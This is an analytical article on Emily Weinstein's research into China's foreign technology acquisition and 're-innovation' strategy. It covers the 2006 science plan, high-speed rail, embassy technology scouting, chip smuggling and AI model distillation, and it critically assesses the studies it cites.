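# Emily Weinstein on China's technology transfer and "re-innovation" strategy

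## Weinstein's work and the Chinese policy of re-innovation

Emily Weinstein is an American analyst of Chinese science and technology policy. She writes mainly about technology transfer (the movement of technical knowledge, designs, equipment or skilled people between countries or organisations) and about how the United States should respond when the technology goes to China. She argues that Beijing gathers foreign technology to rework it into its own products, and that American policy fails if it treats the result as copying. The Chinese word for this reworking is *zaichuangxin*, or "re-innovation", and Chinese planners were using the idea long before she took it up.

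Most of her published work, much of it with co-authors, comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. She first worked there on China's science system, flows of scientific talent and technology transfer. Later, as a research fellow, she worked on American competitiveness in artificial intelligence, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2022 biography, *Emily Weinstein*. She has testified twice before the commission, which advises Congress, in March 2021 and in 2022. In her 2021 testimony, she discussed Chinese university investment firms and military-civil fusion (Beijing's effort to pool civilian and military technology).

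She was also a nonresident fellow at the National Bureau of Asian Research and at the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, where her research focused on research security and export controls, the rules that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. For the Atlantic Council, Engelke and Weinstein (2023) wrote *Global Strategy 2023*, a plan for keeping the American lead in technology. Her last confirmed post is senior adviser in the Commerce Department's Office of the Undersecretary of Industry and Security, which CSET's profile, *Emily S. Weinstein*, lists without a date.

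In a comment to *Foreign Policy* that CSET reposted, Weinstein objected to ranking countries in AI by their research output, because a country can publish many papers on a technology without being able to commercialise it. Chinese planners had similarly worried that China could buy a technology without being able to build on it.

### The plan of 2006

In February 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, published *The National Medium- and Long-Term Program for Science and Technology Development (2006-2020)*. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the main targets the same day in *China maps out plan for science development* (2006). By 2020 China was to spend 2.5 percent of its GDP on research and development and cut its reliance on foreign technology to 30 percent or less.

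The plan grew out of disappointment with Beijing's long-standing policy of offering foreign companies access to Chinese customers in return for technology. Cao, Suttmeier and Simon (2006), in *China's 15-year science and technology plan*, credit this "market for technology" strategy with helping to make China the world's manufacturing centre. But dependence on foreign technology kept growing, and royalties reduced already thin profit margins.

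Some Chinese economists wanted to keep relying on transfers from multinationals, arguing that these were still the cheapest way to upgrade at China's level of development. Most of the scientists and engineers disagreed. They thought foreign companies would no longer hand over the advanced technology that Chinese manufacturers now needed, and noted that China had given up some of its bargaining tools when it joined the World Trade Organization. According to Cao and colleagues, the scientists and engineers won, and the text of the plan supports this account. Its drafters warned that a country which imports technology without absorbing it weakens its own research and falls further behind. They wrote that "core technologies cannot be purchased" in areas critical to the economy and to security.

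Their remedy was "indigenous innovation" (*zizhu chuangxin*). The phrase caused confusion from the start. Some readers took it for a return to Maoist self-reliance, and one official at the science ministry suggested it might be best to drop the adjective. The plan defines the term more broadly than the phrase suggests, covering original innovation; integrated innovation, which combines existing technologies in new ways; and re-innovation, which starts from the "assimilation and absorption of imported technology". By this definition, a product can count as indigenous even if its design came from abroad, provided Chinese engineers have absorbed and improved it.

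### Introduce, digest, absorb, re-innovate

China's policy formula for turning imported technology into domestic products has four steps: introduce, digest, absorb and re-innovate (*yinjin, xiaohua, xishou, zaichuangxin*), or IDAR. The English acronym and the account of the steps below come from Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist in Chinese defence technology at the University of California, San Diego, and co-authors. Cheung (2014), in *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research*, finds the clearest official statement of the formula in a supplement to the 2006 plan. Eight government agencies, including the planning commission and the ministries of finance and commerce, issued the supplement in July of that year. Its central goal, according to Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019) in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*,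 was to create an apparatus that would bring in foreign technology and turn out products China could effectively claim as homegrown.

The first step, introduction, means acquiring a technology. Firms and state bodies import equipment, sign transfer agreements, host foreign research centres, recruit people, search open publications and, in some cases, spy. In the defence sector, research organisations set the technical requirements that guide the collectors, though Cheung concedes that outsiders know little about how this works. This step yields a machine, a set of drawings or a body of data that perhaps nobody in China fully understands yet.

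Digestion is largely the work of analysts. China has a network for analysing and distributing technical information, with about 400 centres and 50,000 staff according to a 2006 assessment that Cheung cites. Only around 35 of the centres belong to the central government. Analysts across the network use mostly public sources, such as journals, news media and websites, to produce analysis that laboratories and factories can use.

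At the third step, absorption, engineers combine what they have digested with technology that China already has. According to Cheung, the national engineering research centres lead this work, with help from company technology centres, state key laboratories and recruited foreign experts. Much of the work takes place in joint ventures, and some of it is unauthorised reverse engineering. The result is a design that Chinese industry can develop for manufacture, often still with foreign parts. Cheung's example from 2014 is the C919 airliner, for which Chinese firms were building the fuselage while Western companies supplied the engines and avionics.

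The sequence is named after re-innovation, the step in which manufacturers put a changed version into production. Cheung sees a bottleneck at this step because China lacked much of the precision manufacturing that high-technology products need.

Cheung's scheme borrows the idea of absorptive capacity from management research, where it means an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge. The scheme's first two steps give a country potential capacity, and only the last two turn it into output. China struggled for decades to get from one to the other. In 1975 an aero-engine company in Xi'an signed a deal to build the Rolls-Royce Spey jet engine under licence, bought the machine tools and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training. The Chinese version took nearly three decades, longer than Western or Russian companies need to develop a new generation of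 military engine. According to Cheung and colleagues, serious state support for absorption began only at the end of the 1990s.

They also place re-innovation on a scale that runs from close copying to radical invention. It ranks above plain duplication because the product can differ considerably from its model and takes real research, but they class it as an advanced form of imitation, with reverse engineering as one of its main methods. They do not treat it as uniquely Chinese. Japanese and South Korean firms caught up in much the same way between the 1950s and the 1990s, through contracts that gave them blueprints, staff exchanges and access to manufacturing methods.

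### High-speed trains

Cheung names high-speed rail and aviation as sectors at the forefront of IDAR, and high-speed trains illustrate all four steps. In 2003, three years before the 2006 plan, the State Council resolved to build a line from Beijing to Shanghai and found that Chinese companies could not supply the trains. A railway ministry spokesman later said that catching up on their own might have taken them more than a decade. Barrett (2014), in *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development*, reconstructs what happened next, largely from Chinese state media.

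The ministry opened bidding in June 2004 for trains that could run at 200 km/h. Foreign firms had to sign transfer agreements with Chinese manufacturers before they could bid. They also had to hand over key technology in full, pass on later improvements, and accept a Chinese brand on the finished train. Most of them tolerated these terms because the market was so large. Bombardier of Canada won an order for 40 trains, Alstom of France won one for 60, and Kawasaki Heavy Industries of Japan won another for 60, with a design based on a Shinkansen bullet train. Siemens of Germany asked for €390 million for the technology transfer alone and lost. It returned in 2005 with lower prices and a promise of comprehensive transfer, and won an order for 60 faster trains.

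The delivery schedule for Kawasaki's order had the Chinese side digest the technology in stages. Three trains were to arrive complete from Japan, the Chinese side would assemble the next six, and the manufacturer CSR Sifang, in Qingdao, would build the remaining 51 with the transferred technology. A post on the LSE blogs notes that the foreign suppliers also had a contractual duty to teach their partners how to build the trains. This is very different from reverse-engineering a stolen component in a laboratory. Barrett thinks a badly drafted transfer agreement may threaten a Western firm more than cyber-espionage does, because training often comes with the drawings.

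The state brought in its research system to absorb the imported technology. In February 2008 the science and railway ministries agreed to develop technology for trains running at 350 km/h and above, secure Chinese intellectual property rights and pursue exports. The programme drew on nearly 10 billion yuan, 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 national laboratories and engineering centres. The steps overlapped in practice. CSR, Sifang's parent company, dates production of its first 350 km/h trains to December 2007, two months before the ministries signed the agreement.

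Re-innovation followed in 2008, when CSR ended its cooperation with Kawasaki and began to build further models on its own. The licensed Shinkansen had become the CRH2A, and the new models were the CRH2B, CRH2C and CRH2E. CSR marked the technology for export.

Kawasaki objected most to the exports. Harada Takuma, who had worked on the project for the company, told Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train?*, that the licence limited the technology to use inside China. When Chinese applicants filed for international patents on train assemblies, hulls and suspension parts, Kawasaki's chairman threatened legal action if the filings broke the agreements, according to China Economic Review's *China denies Japanese rail patent infringement claims*. China's railway ministry denied any violation. A Chinese rebuttal in *Rail Patents 'Do Not Violate IPR'*, on the website of China's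 patent office (CNIPA), compared the rise in train speeds from 250 to 350 km/h to Japan's progress from 100 to 200 km/h with the help of European technology. In China Daily's *IPR fears won't derail bullet train exports* (2013), the official Cao Jianlin still maintained that China had developed its own version through years of innovation.

The Chinese reply, which concerned engineering, only partly addressed Kawasaki's complaint about a contract. Even if a train is faster than the model it was based on, building it can still breach the licence under which its makers learned the technology. No court ruled on the contract, because Kawasaki dropped its planned lawsuit.

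It is less clear how much of the engineering was Chinese. An Alstom executive said in 2010 that about 90 percent of the high-speed technology used in China came from foreign partnerships or equipment, but that is a competitor's estimate. Higher speeds show that the trains changed, but not how much of the foreign design remained. In Fitzpatrick's account, some Chinese engineers claimed less than their ministry would have liked, and one rail technician spoke of "standing on the shoulders of giants". Foreign firms also differed on how much they had shared. Bombardier's China president boasted in 2007 of transferring whatever the Chinese market needed, while Alstom's chief executive claimed in 2011 that Alstom had kept its key technology and that Siemens had let know-how leak.

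The commercial outcome is less disputed. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank that wants rich countries to restrict Chinese rail firms, put CRRC's global market share at 70 percent. CRRC was formed from CSR and its main domestic rival.

### From the plan to Weinstein's essay

In 2015 Beijing launched Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy to lift Chinese manufacturing from the third tier of the global value chain to the first by the mid-2040s. It called for higher quality, more innovation and less dependence on foreign suppliers. In *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, Cheung (2025) judges progress on reducing that dependence to be mixed.

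China still pursues re-innovation despite the change in emphasis. Cheung describes a two-track system in which a well-funded push for original research runs alongside the older apparatus for absorbing foreign technology. National spending on research and development reached 2.6 percent of GDP in 2023, slightly above the 2006 plan's target for 2020. Even so, Cheung expects a world-class system of original innovation to take at least another ten to twenty years.

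Weinstein discusses re-innovation in an essay for Brookings, *Beijing's 're-innovation' strategy is key element of U.S.-China competition*. She uses the single term *zaichuangxin* and leaves out the four-step formula. She argues that China's technology transfer system exists so that the country can re-innovate foreign technology at home, and that American policymakers who expect only copies will misread what Beijing is trying to do. Cheung and colleagues classify re-innovation as advanced imitation, whereas she treats it as the Chinese form of innovation. Judging by its place in CSET's list of her publications, the essay dates from between August 2021 and June 2022. It describes the Communist Party's 2021 centenary celebrations as still under way.

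## How China acquires foreign technology

After a panel discussion with Weinstein and her colleague Ryan Fedasiuk, CSET described China's ways of acquiring foreign know-how as legal, illegal and extralegal, meaning not clearly covered by any law. In a 2019 CSET paper on Chinese access to foreign AI technology, Hannas and Chang judged that the main practices behind AI-related transfers are not illegal, and that many of the transfers, possibly most, are unmonitored and unknown outside China. Imbrie and Fedasiuk (2020) say in *Untangling the Web* that Western intelligence agencies understand many of these routes poorly because the routes are legal or extralegal.

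### Licit, illicit and extralegal channels

Investment and licensing are usually legal. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) gives the example of Huadong Medicine, a Hangzhou company that entered an exclusive $30 million investment and commercialisation partnership with the biotechnology firm MediBeacon in 2019.

Joint ventures are also legal when both partners want them. Their status is less clear when Beijing makes them a condition of selling in China, as it did in the car industry. Chinese regulations impose the condition, but Minnich points out in *Re-Innovation Nation* (2022) that China had pledged not to tie market access to technology transfer once it joined the World Trade Organization.

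Talent programmes are mostly extralegal. According to Zweig and Kang (2020), the Communist Party created the best known of them, the Thousand Talents Program, in 2008 to reverse a brain drain, and its founder did not intend it as a way to steal American technology. They date the first problematic change to 2010, when a part-time track let participants hold posts in China and abroad at the same time. Holding a second job is not in itself a crime, but *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* (Brazil, 2025) reports that some participants must hide the nature of their Chinese work from their foreign employers. It also describes the German scientist Ulf Leonhardt, who was not told that his research was benefiting a military project.

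Overseas professional associations fall in the same grey area. In December 2000, the Silicon Valley Chinese Overseas Business Association signed an agreement with Sichuan province's overseas Chinese affairs office, promising to recommend scientific and technical talent to the province. *Overseas Professionals and Technology Transfer to China* (Fedasiuk and Weinstein, 2020) reprints the agreement.

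Shell companies and other intermediaries are illicit when they are used to get around export law. In April 2021 Qin Shuren, a Chinese citizen, pleaded guilty to setting up an intermediary company to export hydrophones, underwater microphones that can be used in anti-submarine warfare. CNA (2022) identifies the recipient as Northwestern Polytechnical University, a military research institution already under American trade restrictions.

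Cyber theft is plainly illicit. In April 2026 testimony, Andrew Lohn of CSET cited Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign against Google and other companies that Google disclosed in 2010 (summarised in CSET 2026).

A single effort can combine several channels. By 2003 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had hired 100 employees away from its Taiwanese competitor TSMC, according to Brazil. Recruiting a rival's staff is usually lawful, but TSMC sued twice for theft of trade secrets, and SMIC paid millions to settle.

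### Technology in exchange for market access

The best figures are for market access. Minnich, a political scientist, counted formal central government policies that offer access to the Chinese market in return for technology transfers to Chinese firms. He calls these policies "technology extractors" and includes limits on foreign ownership (such as compulsory joint ventures), local content requirements and preferences in government procurement. He went through more than 500 pages of regulations and found 53 such policies in place in 2002 and 339 in 2012. Strategic industries accounted for 85 percent of the increase.

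Beijing applied the policies unevenly. Between 1995 and 2015 it introduced 29 ownership restrictions in civilian aircraft manufacturing and 24 in cars, but none in semiconductor-related products. Minnich attributes the difference to bargaining power. Foreign carmakers wanted Chinese customers, which gave Beijing leverage over them. In semiconductors, China largely imported foreign parts, processed them and exported the result, so it needed the foreign firms for jobs and for access to buyers overseas. SCCEI's *Assessing the Strengths and Limitations of China's Technology Transfer Policies*, a Stanford summary of his work, reports that the expected number of these policies falls from four to almost zero as the share of a strategic industry's imports tied to processing and re-export approaches 100 percent.

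Minnich counted rules rather than the technology transferred under them. He left out local policies, and he also left out informal pressure because he could not measure it systematically. The six-fold figure also describes a period that has ended. Minnich reports in his doctoral thesis, *Re-Innovation Nation* (2023), that the use of these policies fell "equally dramatically after 2015", so it was well past its peak by the time Weinstein was publishing on the subject.

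### How the science ministry searches abroad

The *Wish List* study examines a less visible channel, China's embassies. Weinstein wrote it with Fedasiuk and Anna Puglisi, a former US national counterintelligence officer for East Asia. It focuses on China's science and technology (S&T) diplomats, more than 140 science ministry staff who look for foreign technology that Chinese firms could use.

The search for foreign technology begins in China, where the ministry has companies and research institutes describe the technology they need on forms. Fedasiuk and colleagues print translations of several. An applicant can tick "purchase of a complete set of technologies for digestion and absorption", which uses the terms of IDAR, or choose key know-how, joint research or training abroad. Another box is for indicating whether the technology is under foreign export restrictions. A separate form for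 recruiting experts has a box for considering only ethnic Chinese candidates and another for candidates who bring technology with them.

The ministry shares these needs with the diplomats, who look for matching technology in their host countries. They draw on Chinese professional associations, student groups and the United Front, a network of party-sponsored organisations that carries out influence work abroad. When they find a promising company or laboratory, they write a short report on its technology and how it might cooperate with a Chinese partner. The ministry publishes these reports in a public monthly bulletin.

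Matchmaking events bring the two sides together for one-on-one negotiations. A diaspora association in Sweden held one in 2014 that attracted 400 European businesses. In Houston, the Chinese consulate co-sponsored a series between 2017 and 2019 that drew about 300 American businesses a year.

A 2018 report from the Houston consulate gives an example of the kind of deal that might follow. Carmell Therapeutics, a Carnegie Mellon University spin-off that makes healing materials from human plasma, wanted to raise $20 million. According to the consulate, it also sought a joint venture in China that would own all of its intellectual property there. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite this as evidence that S&T diplomats are central to the coercion that many Western firms report facing in China. But if the consulate described Carmell's wishes correctly, the company seems to have been trying to raise money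 rather than acting under duress.

### What was on the list

Fedasiuk and colleagues reviewed every report in the bulletin from 2015 to 2020. They counted 642 projects from 335 companies, universities, research institutions and individuals in 37 countries. About a quarter of the projects concerned biopharmaceuticals and medical devices, the largest category. The sorting was fairly rough. When two of the authors independently labelled the same 100 reports, they agreed on 67 percent.

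They also found that 171 of the 642 projects, or 27 percent, mentioned AI. This figure comes from a keyword search that included the Chinese for "automatic", "unmanned", "robot" and "prediction" alongside "deep learning" and "artificial intelligence". A search this broad could well have counted one project that was an automatic floor-cleaning machine, and the true share of AI projects is probably lower.

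Russia supplied the most projects (112), followed by the United States (77, or just under 12 percent), the United Kingdom (62) and Japan (57). Fedasiuk and colleagues put the share of US allies at more than 70 percent and conclude that the United States cannot deal with the problem alone. Their figure must include the United States itself, which is a NATO member. Russia and the United States together supplied 189 projects, and 16 of the other countries were not formal allies, so the allies alone could have supplied at most 68 percent. The allies' minimum share is about 58 percent, a clear majority that still supports the conclusion.

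The country totals partly reflect how active Chinese diplomats were in each country. The Houston consulate filed 69 of the 77 American projects. After the US government closed it in July 2020, only one more American project appeared in the bulletin. It seems unlikely that this drop came from Chinese firms losing interest in American technology.

### How often the search led to a deal

Fedasiuk and colleagues conclude that the diplomats are "largely successful" in acquiring foreign technical information. To test this, they investigated a random sample of 30 of the 81 company projects that diplomats had filed in 2015 and 2016. In 14 cases, the company had partnered with a Chinese firm or "otherwise exposed" its intellectual property. Eight companies had not, and there was too little evidence to tell for the remaining eight.

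Only seven of the entries in their table of the 14 cases record an agreement, licence, investment or purchase with a Chinese partner. Yet at one point they describe all 14 as technologies that Chinese firms had "successfully acquired" through finance or licensing deals, joint ventures or purchases.

The other seven rely on much weaker evidence. RotaChrom, a Hungarian drug-purification company, exhibited at an industry conference in China. Greencomm of South Korea attended a conference in Chengdu. Denso of Japan expanded its own technical centre in Shanghai. The entry for Tribosonics, a British sensor maker, rests on one software developer who left to become an e-commerce product manager in Shenzhen. The study contains no evidence that he used any valuable knowledge he may have taken there.

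Some of the events also came before the report that supposedly led to them. A Chinese environmental company announced its purchase of Norway's Goodtech five days before the embassy in Oslo recommended investing in the company. The American company Orbital Traction pitched to Chinese investors six months before the Houston consulate reported on it, and an Austrian firm presented an aircraft concept in Shanghai more than three years before diplomats in Vienna wrote about it. Fedasiuk and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the diplomats may have been slow to publish or may have been building on existing relationships.

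Excluding Goodtech, six of the 30 companies (one in five) have a deal that became public after the diplomats' report, compared with "about half" in the study's summary. The real figure could be higher, since companies do not announce every deal and eight cases remained unclear.

Even six well-documented deals would not show that the diplomats caused them, because the study has no comparison group of similar foreign companies that the diplomats never listed. Many of the listed companies were already looking for Chinese partners, and some would surely have found them without the diplomats. The Greek drug maker UniPharma, for instance, was seeking Chinese distributors when the embassy in Athens wrote about it.

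The most persuasive case is outside the sample of 30. In January 2016, S&T diplomats in Belgium recommended partnerships with Leuven Instruments, which supplies semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Eleven months later, the company and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded a joint venture in Jiangsu. The technology was important to Chinese planners, and the Chinese partner belonged to the state. But the joint venture's chief executive had a doctorate from the University of Leuven, so personal ties may have mattered as much as the diplomats' report.

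Fedasiuk and colleagues call the wish list "a signal of intent, not capability". It is strong evidence of intent, because the ministry wrote the reports for its own firms and had little reason to disguise what it wanted. Fedasiuk and colleagues also argue that China differs from most other countries that scout for technology because it uses diplomats to serve private companies, but they do not examine any other country's programme.

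### Overseas professional associations

In a 2020 study, Fedasiuk and Weinstein examined the associations that S&T diplomats draw on abroad. They compiled a list of 208, mostly members of two large federations or partners in a Chinese talent-recruitment plan, and included 50 others they found while searching. Keyword searches of the associations' "About Us" pages identified 126 (61 percent) that advertised transferring technology to China. The most common activity was exchanging technical information, advertised by 102 associations, while 67 advertised bringing scientists to China and 27 mentioned specific state talent plans. Fewer than a third of the 126 were in the United States.

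Fedasiuk and Weinstein estimate that these associations have about 145,000 members. They took 123,440 from the websites of 55 groups and assumed 350 members, the median in their data, for each of the other 71. The total counts members, not people who transfer technology, and they note that members may not know what their association advertises.

The method probably overstates the share of associations involved. The keywords include ordinary phrases such as "exchange and cooperation", and the term "overseas Chinese" counts as a sign of bringing scientists to China, so an association could qualify just by describing its members. The sample has a similar bias, because one of the federations exists partly to bring overseas talent and technology to China. Fedasiuk and Weinstein say that their sample is not necessarily representative, so the 61 percent figure does not necessarily hold for Chinese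 associations in general.

Fedasiuk and Weinstein's comparison of websites is more telling. Of 53 associations with both Chinese and English pages, 20 had left substantial material out of the English version. Nineteen of those 20 advertised technology transfer in Chinese but not in English. Fedasiuk and Weinstein acknowledge that careless translation may explain some of the omissions. But only one of the 12 associations that did not advertise technology transfer at all had left out substantial material, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

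Fedasiuk and Weinstein say they cannot tell which associations work for the Chinese state and which share knowledge because scientists generally do. They cite Yang Chunlai, a former president of an association of Chinese-American scientists and engineers, who pleaded guilty in 2012 to stealing source code from a derivatives exchange company in Chicago. But they present no evidence that the association took part in the theft.

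### Smuggled chips and distilled models

In 2025 and 2026 the most important channels for AI were chip smuggling and training models on a rival's outputs. Smuggling is an old method, but it now happens on a larger scale. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro with smuggling at least $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. Choudhury (2026) reports in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* that they allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an inspector. In August prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers, which companies use to train AI models. The prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Dent (2026) notes in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting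 prohibited AI servers to China* that the trade apparently continued even though Washington had relaxed its limits on chip exports.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes methods similar to Qin Shuren's: companies that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. Other buyers may not need to smuggle. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned firms based in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips, and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. Buying a chip inside the United States is not the same as exporting it, so parts of this route may be extralegal.

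Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American AI company Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), three American security agencies said in September that those three companies and three others, including Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models.

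Distillation is hard to classify. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models, but complains of fake accounts and breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026) that the whole industry uses the technique and that the American charges are meant to hold China back. His argument answers an objection to distillation itself, but not the charge about fake accounts.

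It is also unclear how much Chinese developers gained from distillation. Dmitri Alperovitch, an investor and security expert quoted in Just Security, believes it explains part of their rapid progress. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure its role in China's wider AI sector. At least one large developer, ByteDance, seems to have avoided the practice. In 2023 it reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

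The Chinese government's role is less visible here than in the *Wish List* study, where ministry officials find the technology and introduce the buyer. The American agencies said only that Beijing was probably aware of distillation. Lohn described China's incentives as mixed, since it had banned American models and restricted chip purchases while still actively trying to acquire both.

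## How foreign technology becomes Chinese innovation, and why Weinstein thinks it matters

In her Brookings essay, Weinstein argues against treating China as a copier, because the Chinese state has also built the means to adapt the foreign technology it acquires. She warns against a "myopic focus on technology transfer", although she has spent much of her career documenting it.

China clearly has laws, funds and programmes for adapting foreign technology, but it is harder to show that they explain why Chinese products improve, because companies everywhere rework foreign ideas without government help.

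### The means of conversion

Chinese officials call turning a research result into a product or process "conversion". China's legislature passed the main law on conversion in 1996 and amended it in 2015. Under the amended text, in CSET's 2021 translation, state research institutes and universities may decide whether to sell a discovery, license it or exchange it for shares in a company. They keep the income, but at least half of the net proceeds from a sale or licence must go to the people who made important contributions. Government departments must consider an institution's record on conversion when they evaluate it and decide on its funding.

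These rules, like the American Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, are meant to move discoveries out of the laboratory, which many countries have trouble doing. The Chinese law contains no provision on absorbing imported technology, although it allows Chinese enterprises to work with overseas partners.

Fedasiuk and colleagues see a more direct link to foreign technology, writing that Article 6 brings overseas organisations under the law, so that their intellectual property "may be considered fair game". Article 6 does not support this reading. It encourages the use of new technology in China first and requires Chinese owners to follow the relevant rules when they transfer technology abroad. Another article of the law makes people who steal someone else's research liable for compensation. The law could well help a Chinese institute commercialise what it has learned from a foreign partner, but it does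 not authorise the institute to take the partner's intellectual property.

Some of the money for conversion comes from government guidance funds, which are public-private investment funds that Chinese government bodies set up to earn returns and advance industrial policy. Weinstein (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described a fund for military-civil fusion that the finance ministry and the defence industry regulator started in 2018. It had a planned size of 150 billion yuan, with a first phase of 56 billion, and its shareholders include most of the large state-owned arms companies. These figures indicate how much Beijing is willing to spend but don't measure the results.

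The Chinese government launched the 863 programme in March 1986 to fund applied research in high technology, and the 973 programme in 1997 to fund basic science. By 2016, before Weinstein wrote her essay, it had merged both into a new national programme. They matter to her argument because a country needs capable researchers of its own to understand the technology it imports. But 973 in particular funded original science, which is different from reworking foreign technology.

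University reform helped supply the researchers. The "double first-class" programme, which grew out of two earlier schemes to raise the standing of Chinese universities, had 42 universities in the top group of its 2017 list. Many leading universities also own holding companies that bring their research to market. One of Weinstein's main examples is Tsinghua Holdings, which Tsinghua University founded in 2003. One of its subsidiaries invested in a company to promote Tsinghua's research on microscopic mechanical devices, partly for the marine defence industry. Weinstein concedes that it is hard to measure how well these arrangements work.

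Chinese firms described as private often have close ties to the state. Emily de La Bruyère of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, describes one such firm, the optical equipment maker Innolight, in Senate testimony that FDD published as *Innovation in the Crosshairs* (2025). Innolight's founder began his career in the United States and returned to China in 2008 through a government talent programme. The city of Suzhou and a venture capital firm with a presence in California backed the new company. According to Chinese reports, Innolight later became a key supplier to Google and Amazon.

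Multinationals can also train their future competitors without any state research programme. In the early 2000s, Eli Lilly moved part of its research to a technology park in Shanghai, attracted by low costs and government incentives. Other drug companies followed. According to de La Bruyère, some of the employees who led these moves later founded Chinese rivals.

### From civilian technology to the military

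In her March 2021 testimony, Weinstein explains how technology can pass between civilian and military users. Chinese policymakers want private companies and civilian laboratories to supply the armed forces (*mincanjun*, or "spin-on") and defence research to produce civilian goods (*junzhuanmin*, or "spin-off").

Progress towards spin-on had been slow. Companies had to meet secrecy requirements for three years before they could apply for some licences, and slow military procurement discouraged them further. Even so, a state think tank reported in 2019 that the number of private firms qualified for defence contracts had risen from over 500 in 2013 to more than 2,300. The figures don't measure what these firms sold to the military.

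Weinstein's case study is the drone industry. In 2019 the private company Ziyan exhibited armed swarming drones that it claimed could find and attack targets using AI. The head of another drone company credited the government's policy with increasing military demand. Both had something to sell, so their statements are weak evidence of what the drones could do or how much the policy helped.

Later research partly supports her choice of example. In *The Power of Innovation*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kennedy (2026) finds that military-civil fusion has probably not substantially improved Chinese weapons systems, but that commercial firms have probably contributed a good deal to drones, satellites, reusable rockets and AI. Distrust between companies and the military has held back further progress.

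Most of the testimony concerns technology already in China, whatever its origin. The case of Xi'an Overland involves foreign technology more directly. The company is owned by Northwestern Polytechnical University, which received the smuggled hydrophones. In August 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Xi'an Overland for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods in support of Chinese military programmes. The case shows one path from a foreign supplier to the military, but not how much technology moves that way.

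### WeChat, smart cities and the J-20

Weinstein's examples of re-innovation are the messaging app WeChat, Chinese smart cities and the J-20 stealth fighter.

WeChat began in 2011 as a messaging app much like its foreign counterparts. Its owner, Tencent, then added payments, shopping and small programs from other companies, until people could organise much of their daily lives in it. The result is clearly more than a copy, but Tencent built it through ordinary product development and did not have to import and absorb a particular foreign technology. The state helped by blocking foreign rivals such as Facebook, which protected Tencent from competition but did not turn foreign technology into Chinese innovation.

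The smart city has a more definite foreign origin. In 2008, IBM began promoting its "Smarter Planet" idea, which included cities that use sensors and data to manage traffic, energy and public services. Chinese authorities adopted the concept, chose pilot cities and bought systems from Chinese companies, often for surveillance. The state's role makes this a better example than WeChat. Still, IBM was advertising the idea worldwide, and borrowing a concept requires much less absorption than learning to build a Japanese train.

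China's J-20 fighter comes closest to re-innovation. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in California to conspiring to hack American defence contractors. Prosecutors had linked the scheme to data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. The J-20 is not a replica of either, since it has two engines, unlike the F-35, and small wings near the nose that both American fighters lack. Early versions flew with Russian engines, much as the C919 airliner combined a Chinese fuselage with Western engines. How much stolen data the designers used, if any, is not publicly known.

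High-speed rail is a stronger case than any of these because the contracts specify what foreign firms had to hand over, and the later train models show what Chinese manufacturers changed.

### Why patent counts settle little

A patent protects an invention whether or not anyone ever uses it, so patent counts and innovation rankings may be limited evidence that China does more than copy. In her testimony, Weinstein cites a Chinese scholar who calls defence patents with unrealised commercial potential "sleeping beauties". She also cites a 2019 Chinese analysis which estimated that 15 percent of defence technologies reach commercial use in China, compared with 50 to 60 percent in developed countries. That estimate covers only defence research, and it might overstate the problem because it comes from a paper proposing reforms.

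For years, Chinese local governments also paid companies to file patents, which encouraged weak applications. Rankings such as the Global Innovation Index include patents and publications among their indicators, so they have some of the same weaknesses.

A Chinese research paper with international co-authors can count both as Chinese innovation and as access to foreign knowledge. In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, Hannas and Chang (2019) cite a Tsinghua University report that ranked China first in the number of AI papers from 2006 onwards, and add that 53 percent of the papers had international co-authors.

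### Weinstein's exception: advanced chips

Weinstein did not think that China could re-innovate everything. She wrote that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, lacked the tools to make 7-nanometre chips. (The figure is a name for a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean more densely packed circuits.)

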